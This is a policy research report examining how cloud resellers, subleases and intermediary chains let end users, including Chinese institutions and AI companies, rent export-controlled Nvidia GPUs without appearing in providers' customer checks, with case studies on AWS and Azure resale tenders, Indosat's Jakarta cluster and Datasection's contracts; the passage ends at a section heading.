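# Compute resellers, subleases and GPU marketplaces as gaps in cloud customer verification

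## How rented computing power passes from chip owner to user

Infrastructure as a service (IaaS) means renting processors, storage and networks over the internet. The customer runs its own software on someone else's machines, often in another country. AI developers use IaaS to rent GPUs, the chips that do most of the computation for training and running AI models. Customer verification, or know-your-customer (KYC), is a provider's check of who its customer is. Governments care about this check because the United States restricts which foreign companies may buy its most advanced AI chips, and a company that cannot buy a chip may still be able to rent one.

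Customer verification covers the account holder, the person or company that has a contract with the provider. The end user, whose work runs on the chips, may be someone else. Any party between the provider and the end user is an intermediary, and there can be several in a row.

### Why developers rent, and why governments want to know who they are

Developers rent mostly because of cost. In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a comment to the US Commerce Department, Heim and Egan (2023) estimated that a training run of 10^26 operations would take about 48,000 Nvidia H100 chips 60 days at an assumed 40% of their rated speed, or some 69 million chip-hours. At their assumed price of $5 per chip-hour, the rent would be about $350 million. A developer that wanted to own the same machines would have to buy them all before the run began, find a building with enough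 power, and keep them busy afterwards.

Governments care about renting because export controls developed around shipments, and renting lets people use chips without having them shipped. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, says foreign rivals could use large amounts of computing power to pursue weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation, among other things. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, Tang and Tran (2026) call cloud access "a path of least resistance" for companies that cannot import the chips. They also cite reports that actors linked to China used intermediaries to hide their identities from cloud providers.

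Heim and Egan argued that renting out chips gives a provider more control than selling them. A seller loses control at the point of sale, whereas a cloud provider already meters each customer's use for billing and can cut the customer off at any time. But they cautioned that limiting access by country works only if the provider checks its end users well enough. Intermediaries put that condition in doubt, because the provider can still meter use and cut off access but may not know who is using the chips.

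### The chain, link by link

A full chain has at least six parties. The details vary from deal to deal, but a typical division looks like this:

| Party | Contracts with | Money | Login credentials | Records it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Server sellers, large buyers | Receives the price of the chips | None | Sales, shipments, serial numbers |
| Server seller | Chip maker, cloud operator | Pays for chips, receives the price of servers | None after handover | Orders, delivery addresses, serial numbers |
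| Data-center owner | Cloud operator, as its tenant | Receives rent | None, but may control power and access to the building | Lease, visitor logs, power use |
| Cloud operator | Data-center owner, lenders, account holder | Pays rent and interest, receives fees | Controls the machines and opens accounts | Account holder's identity, chip-hours, system logs |
| Reseller or sublessor | Cloud operator, its own customer | Pays the operator, bills the customer | From none to the master login | Its customer's name, invoices |
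| End user | Reseller or sublessor, sometimes the operator too | Pays the reseller or sublessor | Enough to run its software | Its code, data and results |

CoreWeave, an American cloud company that specializes in GPUs, is a real example of the upper half. According to CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report*, it ran 43 data centers at the end of 2025, bought its equipment through chip makers and server manufacturers, and housed it in leased buildings. Its customers generally sign "take-or-pay" contracts, which last about five years on average and require them to pay for a set amount of capacity whether they use it or not. CoreWeave borrows against those contracts to buy more equipment.

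So a lender belongs in the chain as well. What a lender mainly needs to know is whether the account holder will still be paying in year five, and that is a different inquiry from asking who will be running work on the chips by then. (The lender cannot ignore the second matter altogether. US law forbids dealing in controlled goods with knowledge of an export violation, and financing counts as dealing, according to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), a law firm's briefing.)

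CoreWeave's customers also include several of the large general-purpose clouds it competes with. If one of those clouds uses the capacity to serve its own customers, the people using CoreWeave's chips have accounts with that cloud, not with CoreWeave. Long chains between chip owner and user are a normal part of the business, so regulators cannot treat length alone as a sign of evasion.

The operator can see quite a lot about how much computing power a customer uses. Heim and Egan note that providers know the type of chip, the number of chip-hours and how the chips are connected, since customers specify these when they order. Providers also seldom let two customers share one AI chip at the same time, so an operator should be able to work out which account had a given chip at a given hour. It is much harder to establish what the software was doing. Providers promise their customers privacy,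 and some sell "confidential computing", a design that makes it technically impossible for the provider to inspect what the customer is running.

### Who owns a resold account

The lower half of the chain is easiest to follow at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which publishes the terms on which other companies may resell its services. DeMuth and McCormick, in *AWS Control Tower Best Practices for AWS Solution Providers*, define an account's owner as whoever has accepted the AWS customer agreement and owns the email address of the root user, the login with the widest powers. They describe one model in which the end customer owns its accounts and the reseller pays the bill, and another in which the reseller owns everything.

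This difference determines whose name Amazon has. In a guide for customers who buy through a distributor, AWS (2024) says that the company name, email domain and root login on a customer's own account should be the customer's, while the billing and tax details should be the distributor's. On the account that pays, every field is the distributor's. The guide adds that some distributors may instead let customers into the distributor's own AWS accounts, and will explain those arrangements themselves. In that case Amazon's account holder is the distributor, and the end user's name is in the files of the distributor or of a company further down the chain. The guide also allows for sellers who bought "directly or indirectly" from other sellers, so the company that has the user's name may be several companies away from Amazon.

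Even an account in the customer's name may give Amazon less information about the customer than it appears to. A distributor or seller can create the account with the customer's written consent, and DeMuth and McCormick explain that the customer then effectively signs Amazon's agreement as long as its name and email domain are on the account. Resellers do this for ordinary customers as a convenience, but it means that Amazon holds identity details that an intermediary entered and that may not have been verified.

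Payments are a poor way for Amazon to identify a reseller's customer. AWS's *Field Notes* explain that the reseller, not Amazon, invoices the customer, so the money that reaches Amazon comes from the reseller.

Who controls the credentials also varies. One AWS setting lets the distributor see only the customer's usage and invoices, while another gives it full control over what the customer's accounts may do and may let it reach the customer's data. TD SYNNEX (2025), a large distributor, keeps root passwords in an encrypted vault and gives the customer a more limited administrator login. SoftwareOne, a reseller, holds the root login of the paying account because it owes Amazon the money. Holmbring (2026), who runs SoftwareOne's AWS channel business, recalls that buying through a distributor used to mean sharing root credentials, which made some partners uneasy.

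Amazon has been changing this. Since November 2025, AWS (2025) has offered Billing Transfer, which lets a reseller take over a customer's bill while the customer keeps full control of its own management account. SoftwareOne tells its customers that Amazon is phasing out both older models, although Amazon does not yet offer the new one for resale through a second tier of resellers. This looks like an improvement for customer verification, since Amazon gets a direct account holder who is one step nearer to the end user. But it also makes the payer and the holder of the credentials separate companies, so Amazon can learn even less about the user from the payment. The account holder can also still run somebody else's work in the account.

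### Resellers, brokers, sublessors and marketplaces

A reseller buys cloud service from a provider and sells it to customers under its own contract. Customers use resellers for ordinary reasons, such as getting invoices from a company with a local tax registration, help with running the service, or help with keeping costs down. The provider reaches customers in places where it has no sales staff. Whether it also learns the end user's name depends on the account model.

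A broker matches renters with chip providers for a fee, and the renter then signs a contract directly with the provider. Heim and Egan observed in 2023 that anyone who wanted more than 512 AI chips usually had to negotiate for them, which makes a broker's introduction worth paying for. A broker need not weaken customer verification, because the provider still deals directly with the renter, but verification is weaker if the provider takes the broker's word for who the renter is.

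Take-or-pay contracts encourage subleasing because the tenant owes rent even on capacity it doesn't use. A tenant that has reserved a cluster for five years but needs it for only three can sublease it to recover rent for the other two. The provider sees little change, since the account holder is the same, the bills get paid and the chips stay in their racks. If the tenant creates logins for the subtenant inside its own account, a different pattern of use may be the provider's only sign of the sublease. A contract can require the tenant to ask permission first, but the provider has to rely on the tenant to comply.

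Financing can create the same arrangement from the start. A lender wants the tenant to have good credit and sign a long lease, and a young AI company may be unable to do either. A firm with better credit can sign the lease and sublet the chips for shorter terms at a higher price.

A GPU marketplace is a platform that matches owners or leaseholders of GPUs with renters. The owners earn money from chips that would otherwise sit idle, and the renters get a few chips for a few hours without negotiating with anyone. The work of verifying customers may be split, because the platform may know something about both sides while the owner of the machine knows only the platform.

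One company can play several of these roles, even in a single deal, and what it calls itself is a poor guide to which ones it plays. The key question is whether the party that checks identities has ever dealt with the end user.

### What each check can establish

To verify who a corporate customer is, a provider can ask for its registration papers, the names of its key staff and its beneficial owners, the individuals who own or control it. Heim and Egan recommended asking for both staff and owners, because a shell company can otherwise conceal who is behind an account. They also expected some customers to split a large job among several providers so that no single provider would see its full size. Tang and Tran report a rough estimate from a working group at their institute that if a developer can divide a job among ten clusters, a regulator must set the threshold for scrutiny about ten times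 lower to catch it, which draws in many more harmless customers.

These checks cover the provider's direct customer, so an honest reseller can pass them without revealing its own customers. To learn who they are, the provider has to ask the reseller and decide how much to trust the answer. Morgan Lewis advises data centers not to rely on statements backed only by a counterparty's signature.

Location attestation, also known as location verification, is cryptographically signed evidence from a chip or server that supports a claim about where it is. It is meant to reveal diversion, the movement of a chip to a place or owner that its export authorization does not allow, but it can reveal only a change of place. Tang and Tran describe early prototypes that locate a chip only to within a few hundred miles, and Nvidia software that can indicate which country some of its chips are running in. The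 working group valued location attestation mainly as a way to decide which chips to investigate further.

Subleasing a chip through an intermediary does not move the hardware, so it does not affect a location check, and the check cannot detect it. Identifying who is using a particular chip requires knowing where the chip is, which account has it, and whose work that account is running. Location attestation helps establish the first, and the operator's logs help establish the second. Customer verification establishes the third only when the account holder is also the end user.

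### Four questions for any case

News reports about rented chips tend to run several matters together. It helps to ask:

1. Who was the account holder that the provider checked?
2. Who was the end user?
3. What would customer verification and location attestation each have reported?
4. Was the use forbidden at the time?

In a hypothetical case, a cloud operator in Southeast Asia rents a large cluster to a local company, which sublets it to a developer headquartered in China. The local company is the account holder, and the Chinese developer is the end user. Customer verification would correctly identify the account holder as a genuine local business, and location attestation would correctly place every chip in its expected data center, but neither check would reveal the developer.

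This was a failure of verification if the local company hid its tenant from an operator that would have refused it. But the operator may have known about the tenant all along, and the law may have allowed the rental. In that case, a stricter identity check would have produced a name the operator already had, and only a change in the law would have made a difference. Hidden users can also be lawful, since companies have commercial reasons to keep their suppliers private.

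The legal answer also depends heavily on the date. When Heim and Egan wrote in December 2023, US export controls did not prohibit Chinese companies from renting controlled chips through the cloud. In February 2026 Morgan Lewis wrote that there was still no comprehensive ban on Chinese access to data centers, although restrictions on military and weapons-related uses applied. Since May 2025, BIS had also treated it as a warning sign if an IaaS company could not affirm that its users were not headquartered in China. Since November 19, 2026, exporters have needed a license for advanced chips if they know that a data center will use them to give companies headquartered in China "direct or indirect access" to a significant volume of computing power. This wording seems meant to cover access through intermediaries. In the same rule, BIS made claims about the legal status of earlier rentals to Chinese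 companies. The law firm briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) calls those claims contestable. An older rental's lawfulness may therefore be disputed even if nobody disputes who was using the chips.

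## Chinese institutions that reached US clouds through resellers

The best-documented case of Chinese institutions using US clouds through intermediaries comes from *Chinese entities turn to Amazon cloud and its rivals*, a Reuters investigation from August 2024. Baptista, Potkin and Freifeld reviewed more than 50 tender documents, in which public bodies invite bids or announce a supplier, and found that at least 11 state-linked Chinese entities had sought restricted US technology or cloud services over the previous year. Four named AWS, and the reporters wrote that these four went through Chinese intermediary companies rather than dealing directly with Amazon.

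### What the 11 buyers wanted

Reuters' *List of Chinese entities who have turned to the cloud* details each case. The A100 and H100 are Nvidia chips that US rules barred from export to China. Azure is Microsoft's cloud, through which it sells access to OpenAI's models. Such access is priced by the token, a unit of text.

| Buyer | What it sought | Price in yuan | Named supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
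| Shenzhen University | AWS account with A100 and H100 servers | 200,000 | Yunda Technology |
| Fujian Chuanzheng Communications College | AWS account with access to clusters of over 4,000 A100s | 85,000 | Xiamen Hanwei Software Technology |
| Zhejiang Lab | AWS computing power for its own language model | 184,000 (planned) | None |
| National Center of Technology Innovation for EDA (chip-design software) | Overseas AWS account, to use Anthropic's Claude 3 model | 600,000 | None |
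| Sichuan University | 40 million Azure OpenAI tokens | Not given | Sichuan Province Xuedong Technology |
| Chongqing Changan Automobile | Azure OpenAI accounts | Not given | None |
| University of Science and Technology of China (USTC), Suzhou institute | 500 servers with eight A100s each | Not given | Hefei Advanced Computing Center Operation Management |
| Southern University of Science and Technology (SUSTech) | One server with eight A100s for four months | 196,000 | Shenzhen Yunbing Technology |
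| Tsinghua University | At least ten servers with eight A100s each | Almost 500,000 (planned) | Beijing Parallel Technology |
| China Coal Research Institute | Four A100 servers | Not given | None |
| China National Knowledge Infrastructure (an academic database) | Three-year cloud account with A100s | Not given | Inner Mongolia Tongfang Exploration Technology |

Most of these orders were small. Shenzhen University's 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) would rent eight chips for about a month at the $5 per chip-hour that Heim and Egan assumed. Their example of a very large training run would need about 12,000 times as many chip-hours. USTC's order was much bigger, at 4,000 chips, but the documents omit the cloud provider's name and Reuters could not identify the company.

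None of the last five buyers in the table is on record as naming a US cloud. Their tenders show that they wanted to use A100s, but the machines could have been in China, either bought before the export ban or brought in after it.

A tender also shows what a buyer asked for, which may differ from what it later used. The Fujian college's notice mentioned clusters of over 4,000 chips, but at $5 per chip-hour its budget would have paid for 4,000 chips for about 36 minutes. The number seems more likely to describe what AWS offered. AWS told Reuters that most of the tender was for skills training, and that the small part spent on cloud services "did not use any of the restricted AI chips."

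AWS said of the wider findings that it complied with all applicable US laws. Microsoft did not respond. OpenAI said that it does not support its own services in China and that the Azure version operates under Microsoft's policies. Zhejiang Lab was the only one of the 11 buyers to answer. It said that it had not gone through with the purchase, but Reuters could not confirm this.

Amazon knew that it had Chinese customers, but it is harder to establish whether it knew about these particular institutions. Two former executives told Baptista and colleagues that Amazon had sales teams dedicated to Chinese customers. Its Chinese-language posts also promoted AI models, including Claude. After Reuters asked for comment, Amazon added notes to dozens of posts saying that some services were unavailable in its China regions, and took down several others.

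### Renting was lawful

US rules at the time covered exports and transfers of goods, software and technology, and Baptista and colleagues reported that providing access through the cloud did not violate them. In January 2024 the Commerce Department had proposed requiring cloud companies to verify certain users, but the rule was not yet final.

Two of the buyers had some connection to US restricted-party lists. In May 2024, after the institute's tender in March and the award in April, the Commerce Department added USTC to its Entity List, which restricts exports to the organizations it names. At SUSTech, a different department from the one that rented the server had been on the Unverified List since 2022, and anyone doing business with that department had to take extra compliance steps. A provider whose records named only the Hefei or Shenzhen supplier could not have checked either university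 against the lists.

In May 2026, Chinese companies could still legally rent computing power even from data centers inside the United States, according to *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026). The rule BIS issued in November 2026 targets arrangements "involving data centers in third countries" (BIS, 2026).

### What Amazon learns from an authorized reseller

Reuters did not report whether Yunda or Xiamen Hanwei was an authorized AWS reseller. If either was, Amazon should have received more information about the universities than the account names alone suggest.

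The terms in AWS (2021) for sales through distributors required a monthly report on every resold account, whether the customer or the distributor owned it. The report had to give the end customer's company name, email domain, city, country and postal code, whether it was in the commercial or public sector, and which seller had dealt with it. Amazon was therefore supposed to receive the customer's name even when the account was in the distributor's name.

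But the required items did not include a registration number, the customer's owners or any document that would support the name. The seller gave the details to the distributor, which passed them on to Amazon, and a longer chain of sellers would have added more parties that had to report accurately. (The terms name Amazon contracting companies for several parts of the world but none for China, so a Chinese reseller may have worked under different ones.)

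AWS's software for managing resale relationships requires even less information. According to AWS's technical documentation page *CreateRelationship*, the required fields include the customer's account number, a display name of up to 30 characters and a choice between commercial and government sectors. There is no field for a legal name or country, although Amazon may get those from the account or from separate reports.

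Even if Amazon checks a distributor thoroughly, it depends on the distributor's reports to learn which university's work runs in the distributor's account. Amazon also cannot treat the distributor's checks as its own, because distributors and sellers are not agents of AWS for any purpose, according to AWS's *Program Guide for End Customers* (2024).

Under Amazon's terms for the distributor-owned model, the seller must ensure that the customer does not sell, transfer or sublicense its credentials, except to agents or subcontractors working on the customer's behalf. The customer normally gets a limited login, and the distributor must give Amazon 30 days' written notice before handing over the root login. Amazon relies on the seller to enforce the restriction on transferring credentials, but the seller may know no more than Amazon does about what happens in the customer's offices.

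Technical support could give Amazon another chance to meet the customer, but some resellers handle it themselves. In what AWS calls partner-led support, the reseller is the customer's only technical contact. The 2021 terms let Amazon withdraw this arrangement from resellers that did too little to stop customers from contacting Amazon directly. This makes commercial sense, since a company that sells support wants its customers to use it, but it also means that Amazon's engineers may never speak to the people running the work.

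Without the reseller's help, Amazon can see only usage. Its answer about the Fujian college suggests that it could match a tender to an account and tell which chips the account had used, but does not show that it knew who the user was before Reuters asked. Tan notes that cloud providers generally say they do not monitor customers' work, though they are technically able to.

### How Microsoft checks a reseller's customers

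Microsoft's current procedure is stricter. A reseller must register each customer in Microsoft's partner system, and Microsoft then checks the customer's business details. The check usually takes one to three business days, and the customer cannot make new purchases until it is finished. A later change to the company's name or address can trigger another check. Each customer also gets its own tenant, a separate space for its users and services. Microsoft's *Create a customer* requires a valid physical address to create one.

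Microsoft gives the smaller companies in a two-tier chain less freedom than Amazon does. Microsoft's *How to add a new customer record in Partner Center* says that a reseller that buys through a larger provider cannot add a new customer itself and must have the provider do it. The partner must supply a company registration number for customers in 24 countries, including Russia, India and Vietnam but not China. The page gives no reason for leaving China out.

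A check like this should catch many invented companies and careless entries. Sichuan University is a real institution with a real address, so there is no obvious reason it would have failed. The check also does not establish who uses the service after the account is approved. If Xuedong Technology had bought the tokens as a customer in its own right and then supplied them to the university, Microsoft would have verified Xuedong rather than the university.

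### The four questions for Shenzhen University

Shenzhen University's order is the best test of the four questions because the tender names the cloud, the chips, the price and the supplier.

The university paid for an AWS account, but it is unclear whether the account was in the university's name, Yunda's or that of a distributor further up the chain.

The end user was the university, which bought the service for a project that the tender did not specify. Reuters could find this out because Chinese public bodies post their tenders. A private company that bought the same service the same way might leave no public trace.

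**What would each check have reported?** Customer verification would have produced the name of the university or of an intermediary. Yunda is a Chinese company, so if Amazon's check had stopped there, it would still have shown a Chinese customer. That would be enough to enforce a rule against all Chinese customers. It would not be enough for a narrower rule, such as one against particular universities, because Amazon would then have to tell one of Yunda's customers from another. (If the account belonged to a distributor outside China, even the nationality could be missing.)

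Location attestation would not have revealed a discrepancy, because the chips were presumably in Amazon's data centers outside China, where Amazon had declared them to be, and the university used them over the internet. If the A100s in the five tenders that named no US cloud were in China, attestation could in principle have revealed that, but not whether they had arrived before the ban.

The university's use of Amazon's cloud was not forbidden at the time. There is also no sign that anyone hid the university from Amazon, and the university's own tender named both the buyer and the supplier. The case is therefore rather weak evidence that resellers defeat identity checks. Amazon could have known who the user was and still had no legal duty to refuse the order.

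The chip-design center's purchase comes closer to a breach. The center bought an overseas AWS account to use Claude, and Anthropic told Baptista and colleagues that it does not allow customers or end users in China. This restriction was contractual and depended on the user's location, not the location of the chips.

### Reports since 2024

Similar tenders kept appearing. AP's October 2025 investigation, *U.S. Government Helped U.S. Firms Sell Tech Used for Surveillance in China*, describes bids by SDIC Contech, a state-owned technology company, for data analytics on AWS and Azure. The Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, a government-backed research institute whose work includes encryption, sought $280,000 worth of Azure OpenAI services, ten times what Shenzhen University spent. AP lists third-party resellers among the loopholes that Congress has left open, but does not say whether either buyer used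 one.

Bloomberg found documents from June 2025 into 2026 in which Chinese universities with military ties sought Nvidia's more powerful H200 chips. Some tried to buy them through brokers, and others looked for contracts to rent their computing power. Many wanted relatively small quantities. A rental contract does not necessarily involve a US cloud, so these documents are better evidence of continuing demand than of access through resellers.

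The most recent reports mainly cover access to AI models, where the customer sends requests to a model and never controls a chip. The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* quotes an occupant of a Beijing office building who said that six of its about 30 tenants sold access to Claude.

Providers may be getting better at spotting such customers from their behavior. Leiphone's *独家丨AWS、微软中国迎来「Claude封号潮」*, a Chinese report from September 2026, describes a wave of Claude account bans at the China businesses of AWS and Microsoft. One banned account was registered in Singapore but was detected because of a Sunday that China had made a working day to compensate for the Mid-Autumn holiday. Presumably the account was busy that day, when most Singapore offices were closed. Such a pattern can suggest which country the users are in, even if the account holder's documents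 are valid, but it isn't enough to identify them.

There is still little evidence about Chinese use of chips inside the United States. Tan writes that the 11 entities used clouds in third countries, but the Reuters reports do not give the servers' locations. Tan thinks Chinese companies are probably renting from US data centers too, but most likely prefer other countries because the US government has more legal and practical power to collect intelligence within its own borders.

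## Offshore clusters rented to Chinese AI companies in Indonesia and Japan

Chinese AI companies have rented chips by the thousand from data centers elsewhere in Asia, far more than the handful that most universities in the Reuters tenders wanted. Newspapers reported in late 2025 that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, was renting a cluster in Jakarta from an Indonesian telecoms company. Tencent, the owner of WeChat, was reportedly renting chips through Datasection, a Japanese company. INF Tech signed its own contract, but Datasection's filings with the Tokyo Stock Exchange do not name Tencent, and they describe a longer chain of companies than the newspapers did.

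### From Nvidia to INF Tech

In November 2025, The Wall Street Journal traced how Nvidia chips reached Jakarta for use by a Chinese AI company. According to Tom's Hardware's summary of the investigation, *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*, Nvidia sold chips in California to Aivres, a partner that builds AI servers. Aivres then sold 32 racks of Nvidia's GB200 servers to Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison (Indosat) for about $100 million. Each rack holds 72 Blackwell chips, for a total of 2,304. The United States does not allow Nvidia to sell these chips to China. By October 2025, the servers were in place at Indosat's Jakarta site for use by INF Tech, which develops AI for finance and health.

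Fortune (2026) describes Indosat as Indonesia's second-largest mobile operator, an affiliate of the telecoms group Ooredoo, and Nvidia's first cloud partner in the country.

The Journal's sources said that Aivres found INF Tech as a tenant before Indosat bought the servers, and that Indosat bought them once the contract was signed. So Indosat knew who would be renting the machines before it owned them. Aivres acted as a broker as well as a server seller, but this did not hide the tenant, because INF Tech signed with Indosat directly.

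Some people claim that Inspur, a Chinese technology company on a US blacklist for working with the Chinese military, owns part of Aivres, but Aivres does not publish its ownership. Nvidia said its compliance team had evaluated and cleared its partners before they received shipments. That statement concerns the companies that handled the hardware, so it is unclear what Nvidia knew about the tenant.

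The other relationship is with Fudan University in Shanghai, where INF Tech's founder, Qi Yuan, also heads an AI institute. University representatives reportedly took part in the negotiations, but only INF Tech signed. Nobody has shown that Fudan's researchers also use the cluster, but if they do, a check of the account holder would miss them. Qi is an American citizen, so a provider that checked only the founder's passport would miss that the company is headquartered in Shanghai.

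Vikram Sinha, Indosat's chief executive, did not discuss INF Tech by name. Asked about Chinese customers, he said that all foreign customers, whether American or Chinese, face the same rules, and that Indosat supports those that meet them. His answer is reasonable for an Indonesian company following Indonesian law. It also suggests that the procedure was never meant to reject customers for being Chinese, so Indosat could have followed it perfectly and still accepted INF Tech.

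### Why Indosat could rent to a company that could not buy

Lawyers told the Journal that the arrangement was legal. None of Indosat, INF Tech and Fudan was on the Entity List. According to Tom's Hardware, the deal would have been prevented by the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited chip exports worldwide. The Trump administration did not enforce the rule.

According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, exporters have needed a license since November 2023 to supply advanced chips to companies that are headquartered in China or have an ultimate parent there (the company at the top of the ownership chain), even when the chips go to another country. If INF Tech had bought the same 32 racks and put them in the same building, the exporter would presumably have needed a license. It did not need one because Indosat bought the racks and rented them out, although INF Tech's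 software would have run on identical hardware either way.

INF Tech's Shanghai headquarters still gave some reason for caution, because it matched the warning sign that BIS had used since May 2025. That sign is a reason to inquire further, mainly about military or weapons-related use, but it does not ban the tenant. INF Tech told the Journal that it does no research with military applications and complies with US export controls. To test that statement, someone would need to know what the company runs on the chips, which neither its registration papers nor proof that the racks are in Jakarta would show.

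The operator in Jakarta correctly identified its customer and named it in the contract, so customer verification did not fail. Knowing the customer's identity did not oblige the operator to refuse the deal. Critics mostly object to the law that allowed the deal, arguing that Beijing can compel any Chinese company to cooperate with the state, a concern that a better identity check would not address.

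### What the newspapers reported about Tencent

In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that Tencent had gained access to Blackwell chips through Datasection, which sold marketing services until it moved into AI data centers in 2024. MEXC's *Tencent uses Datasection’s Osaka and Sydney data centers* (2025), a reposted account of that report, puts the contracts for this access at more than $1.2 billion. The contracts covered most of Datasection's first 15,000 Blackwell chips for three years, with options to extend. According to the account, a data center outside Osaka was already running thousands of chips for Tencent.

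The identification of Tencent rests on anonymous sources. The Financial Times cited people who knew the deal. Barron's also named Tencent that month, citing one person familiar with the matter, according to Stocktwits' *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Reach China’s Tencent Via Japanese Cloud Service*. Tencent said its use of cloud services was "both transparent and legal," a statement that does not confirm the supplier or the chips. Asianet Newsable reported that when Barron's asked Datasection's chief executive, Norihiko Ishihara, about Tencent, he answered, "I don't say yes; I don't say no."

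None of the companies described the rental as a breach. An Nvidia spokesperson told Barron's that the export rules were designed to let approved companies run clouds outside controlled countries. Ishihara said that Datasection had obtained approvals from the US Commerce Department and Nvidia. If so, American officials approved at least the chips, though it is unclear whether anyone told them who would rent them.

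### What Datasection told its shareholders

Datasection is a listed company, so it has to announce large contracts. It has announced three orders from one customer, which it describes as "one of the world's largest cloud service providers" but does not name, at the customer's request.

| Date of order | Chips | Place | Price | State in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 5,000 B200s, later replaced in the plan by 5,080 B300s | Osaka, later moved to Inzai, near Tokyo | $406 million over three years | Behind schedule |
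| September 2025 | Undisclosed number, owned by another company | Undisclosed | About $33 million a month in early 2026 | Ended, with effect from April 1 |
| October 2025 | 10,000 B200s, later replaced in the plan by B300s | Sydney | About $800 million over three years | Behind schedule |

The B200 and B300 are both Blackwell chips. Datasection's *Notice Regarding Receipt of Large-Scale Order* (2025) gives the price of the Osaka order. The company's October notice, *大口受注に関するお知らせ* ("Notice of a large order", 2025), gives the chip count for Sydney and confirms that the customer was the same.

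These notices support the newspapers' totals. The Osaka and Sydney contracts add up to just over $1.2 billion and 15,000 planned chips. But only 5,000 of those chips were meant for Japan, so the common description of 15,000 chips near Osaka is wrong.

It is also doubtful that the Osaka site was running. Datasection received some of the B200 servers in August 2025, according to its announcement *The First Shipment of GPU Servers Equipped with NVIDIA B200s Has Arrived* (2025), but in December it was still planning to open the data center that month. It later moved the project to Inzai because the customer wanted lower latency, according to Datasection's *固定資産（NVIDIA 製 B300 を搭載した GPU サーバー）の取得に関するお知らせ* (2026), a notice about buying new servers. It was still preparing the Inzai site in July 2026 (Datasection, 2026). Datasection's *Notice Regarding Large-Scale Order* (2025) describes the Sydney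 site as under construction on December 19, so that site was no further along when the newspapers published.

The customer was nevertheless using a lot of computing power by then. Datasection's *大口受注に関するお知らせ* (2025), a December 1 notice with the same title as October's, explains that the customer had asked for extra capacity early. Datasection supplied it from mid-September with GPUs belonging to an unnamed partner. The monthly bill rose from $2.2 million in September to $25.8 million in October.

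The number and location of these chips are not public, but the bill gives a rough estimate of the number. The Osaka contract works out at about $3.09 per chip-hour. At that price, the average bill of $33.2 million a month in early 2026 would have paid for about 14,700 chips. This suggests that the additional order was about as large as the 15,000-chip cluster in the news reports, though the match may be a coincidence, and a different price or type of chip would change the estimate. The additional order may have been in a different country.

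Reports on Datasection's later growth have a similar problem. w.media's *Japan’s Datasection bets on dominance with GPU supercluster ambitions* (2026) reports that 20,180 GPUs were in operation across Japan, Australia and Thailand on May 18, 2026. But in August, the company told shareholders that full-scale operations in all three countries would start later than planned. The reported total may include chips that Datasection had ordered but was not yet running.

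### The companies between the chips and the customer

Datasection dealt with its end customer through a separate company, NowNaw Japan, a Tokyo cloud company founded in October 2022 with share capital of 10 million yen (about $69,000 at the rate Datasection used). Datasection contracted with NowNaw for all three orders and described its agreements with the end customer as "indirect". In its formal results for the year to March 2026, Datasection named NowNaw as its major customer and attributed 30.5 billion yen to it, about nine tenths of all revenue.

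The accounts name NowNaw as the customer, the notices describe an unnamed cloud provider, and the newspapers' sources name Tencent.

Datasection had also commissioned NowNaw to develop the software that manages the clusters, and had outsourced part of the data centers' operation and maintenance to it. According to MEXC's account, the reason for contracting through a partner was to protect client data. A large company might well want that, and intermediaries that do technical work are common in this business. But the arrangement put a company with very little capital behind contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars. A provider checking only NowNaw would have had good reason to ask where the money was coming from.

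Datasection knew who the end customer was, even though its direct contract partner was a different company. It told shareholders that it had no capital or personnel ties with the customer, which it could only say if it knew who the customer was. It also moved a data center to suit the customer and agreed to build the customer a dedicated cluster in Sydney.

The company that owned the chips in the additional order may have known much less. Datasection disclosed in its *Notice Regarding Progress of Previously Disclosed Matter* (August 14, 2026) that it had bought this capacity through Inno Japan, a second Tokyo company, which NowNaw had set up. The same person represented NowNaw and Inno Japan. The capacity passed from the overseas owner to Inno Japan, Datasection, NowNaw and finally the customer. If the owner checked only its direct buyer, it would have found a genuine Japanese business with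 a Tokyo address, but that business was three contracts away from the end user. The notices do not show whether the owner asked further questions.

Asking for beneficial owners would not have closed this gap. In September 2025 one individual held 90% of NowNaw, and by August 2026 Datasection listed a different individual with the same share. A provider that recorded the first name and never asked again would have had an outdated record within a year. More importantly, both names could be accurate without revealing Tencent's involvement, because Tencent was reportedly NowNaw's customer and nothing suggests it was an owner.

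Datasection was closer to a reseller than an operator in the additional order. When Datasection withdrew, NowNaw agreed to pay it $35 million, based on the estimated gross profit for the remaining 18 months. At $33.2 million a month, revenue over those 18 months would have been about $600 million, so Datasection was expecting to keep around 6% of it.

Datasection gave only "various circumstances" as its reason for withdrawing, and made the termination retroactive to April 1. It called the payment a "project structuring and referral fee" and said the amount partly reflected its contribution to making the project happen. A referral fee makes most sense if the rental was going to continue without Datasection, though the notice does not confirm that it did. If the rental continued, the customer kept its chips, but the public lost its main source of information about them, which was Datasection's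 announcements about the contract to a stock exchange.

### What a location check would have found

INF Tech's racks went to Jakarta, as Indosat had said they would, and there is no report that they have moved. A location attestation from each chip would have matched the paperwork. The same applies to the chips that Tencent reportedly used, if they stayed where their owner had declared them to be.

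A location check could have detected a possible move of chips in the Datasection case. Datasection bought 5,000 B200s for Osaka but equipped its Japanese site with B300s instead, and w.media lists a planned cluster of 5,000 B200s in Bangkok. These may be the same machines. w.media attributes the Thai hardware to a different purchase, but that purchase consisted of B300s, and Datasection (2025) announced that all 10,000 were for Sydney. If the machines are the same, attestation would have shown the move from Japan to Thailand, and an official could have asked whether Datasection had permission for it. The official would still have learned nothing about Tencent from the check.

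The two cases call for different remedies. At Indosat, the operator already had the name a regulator would want, but the regulator had no rule to apply. For the additional order at Datasection, a rule could have failed even if one had existed, because the owner of the chips could have checked its direct customer honestly and still recorded only a Tokyo intermediary. A requirement to identify the end user through every contract in between would have helped there, but at Indosat it would only have confirmed the name already on the contract.

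### How much Chinese companies rent abroad

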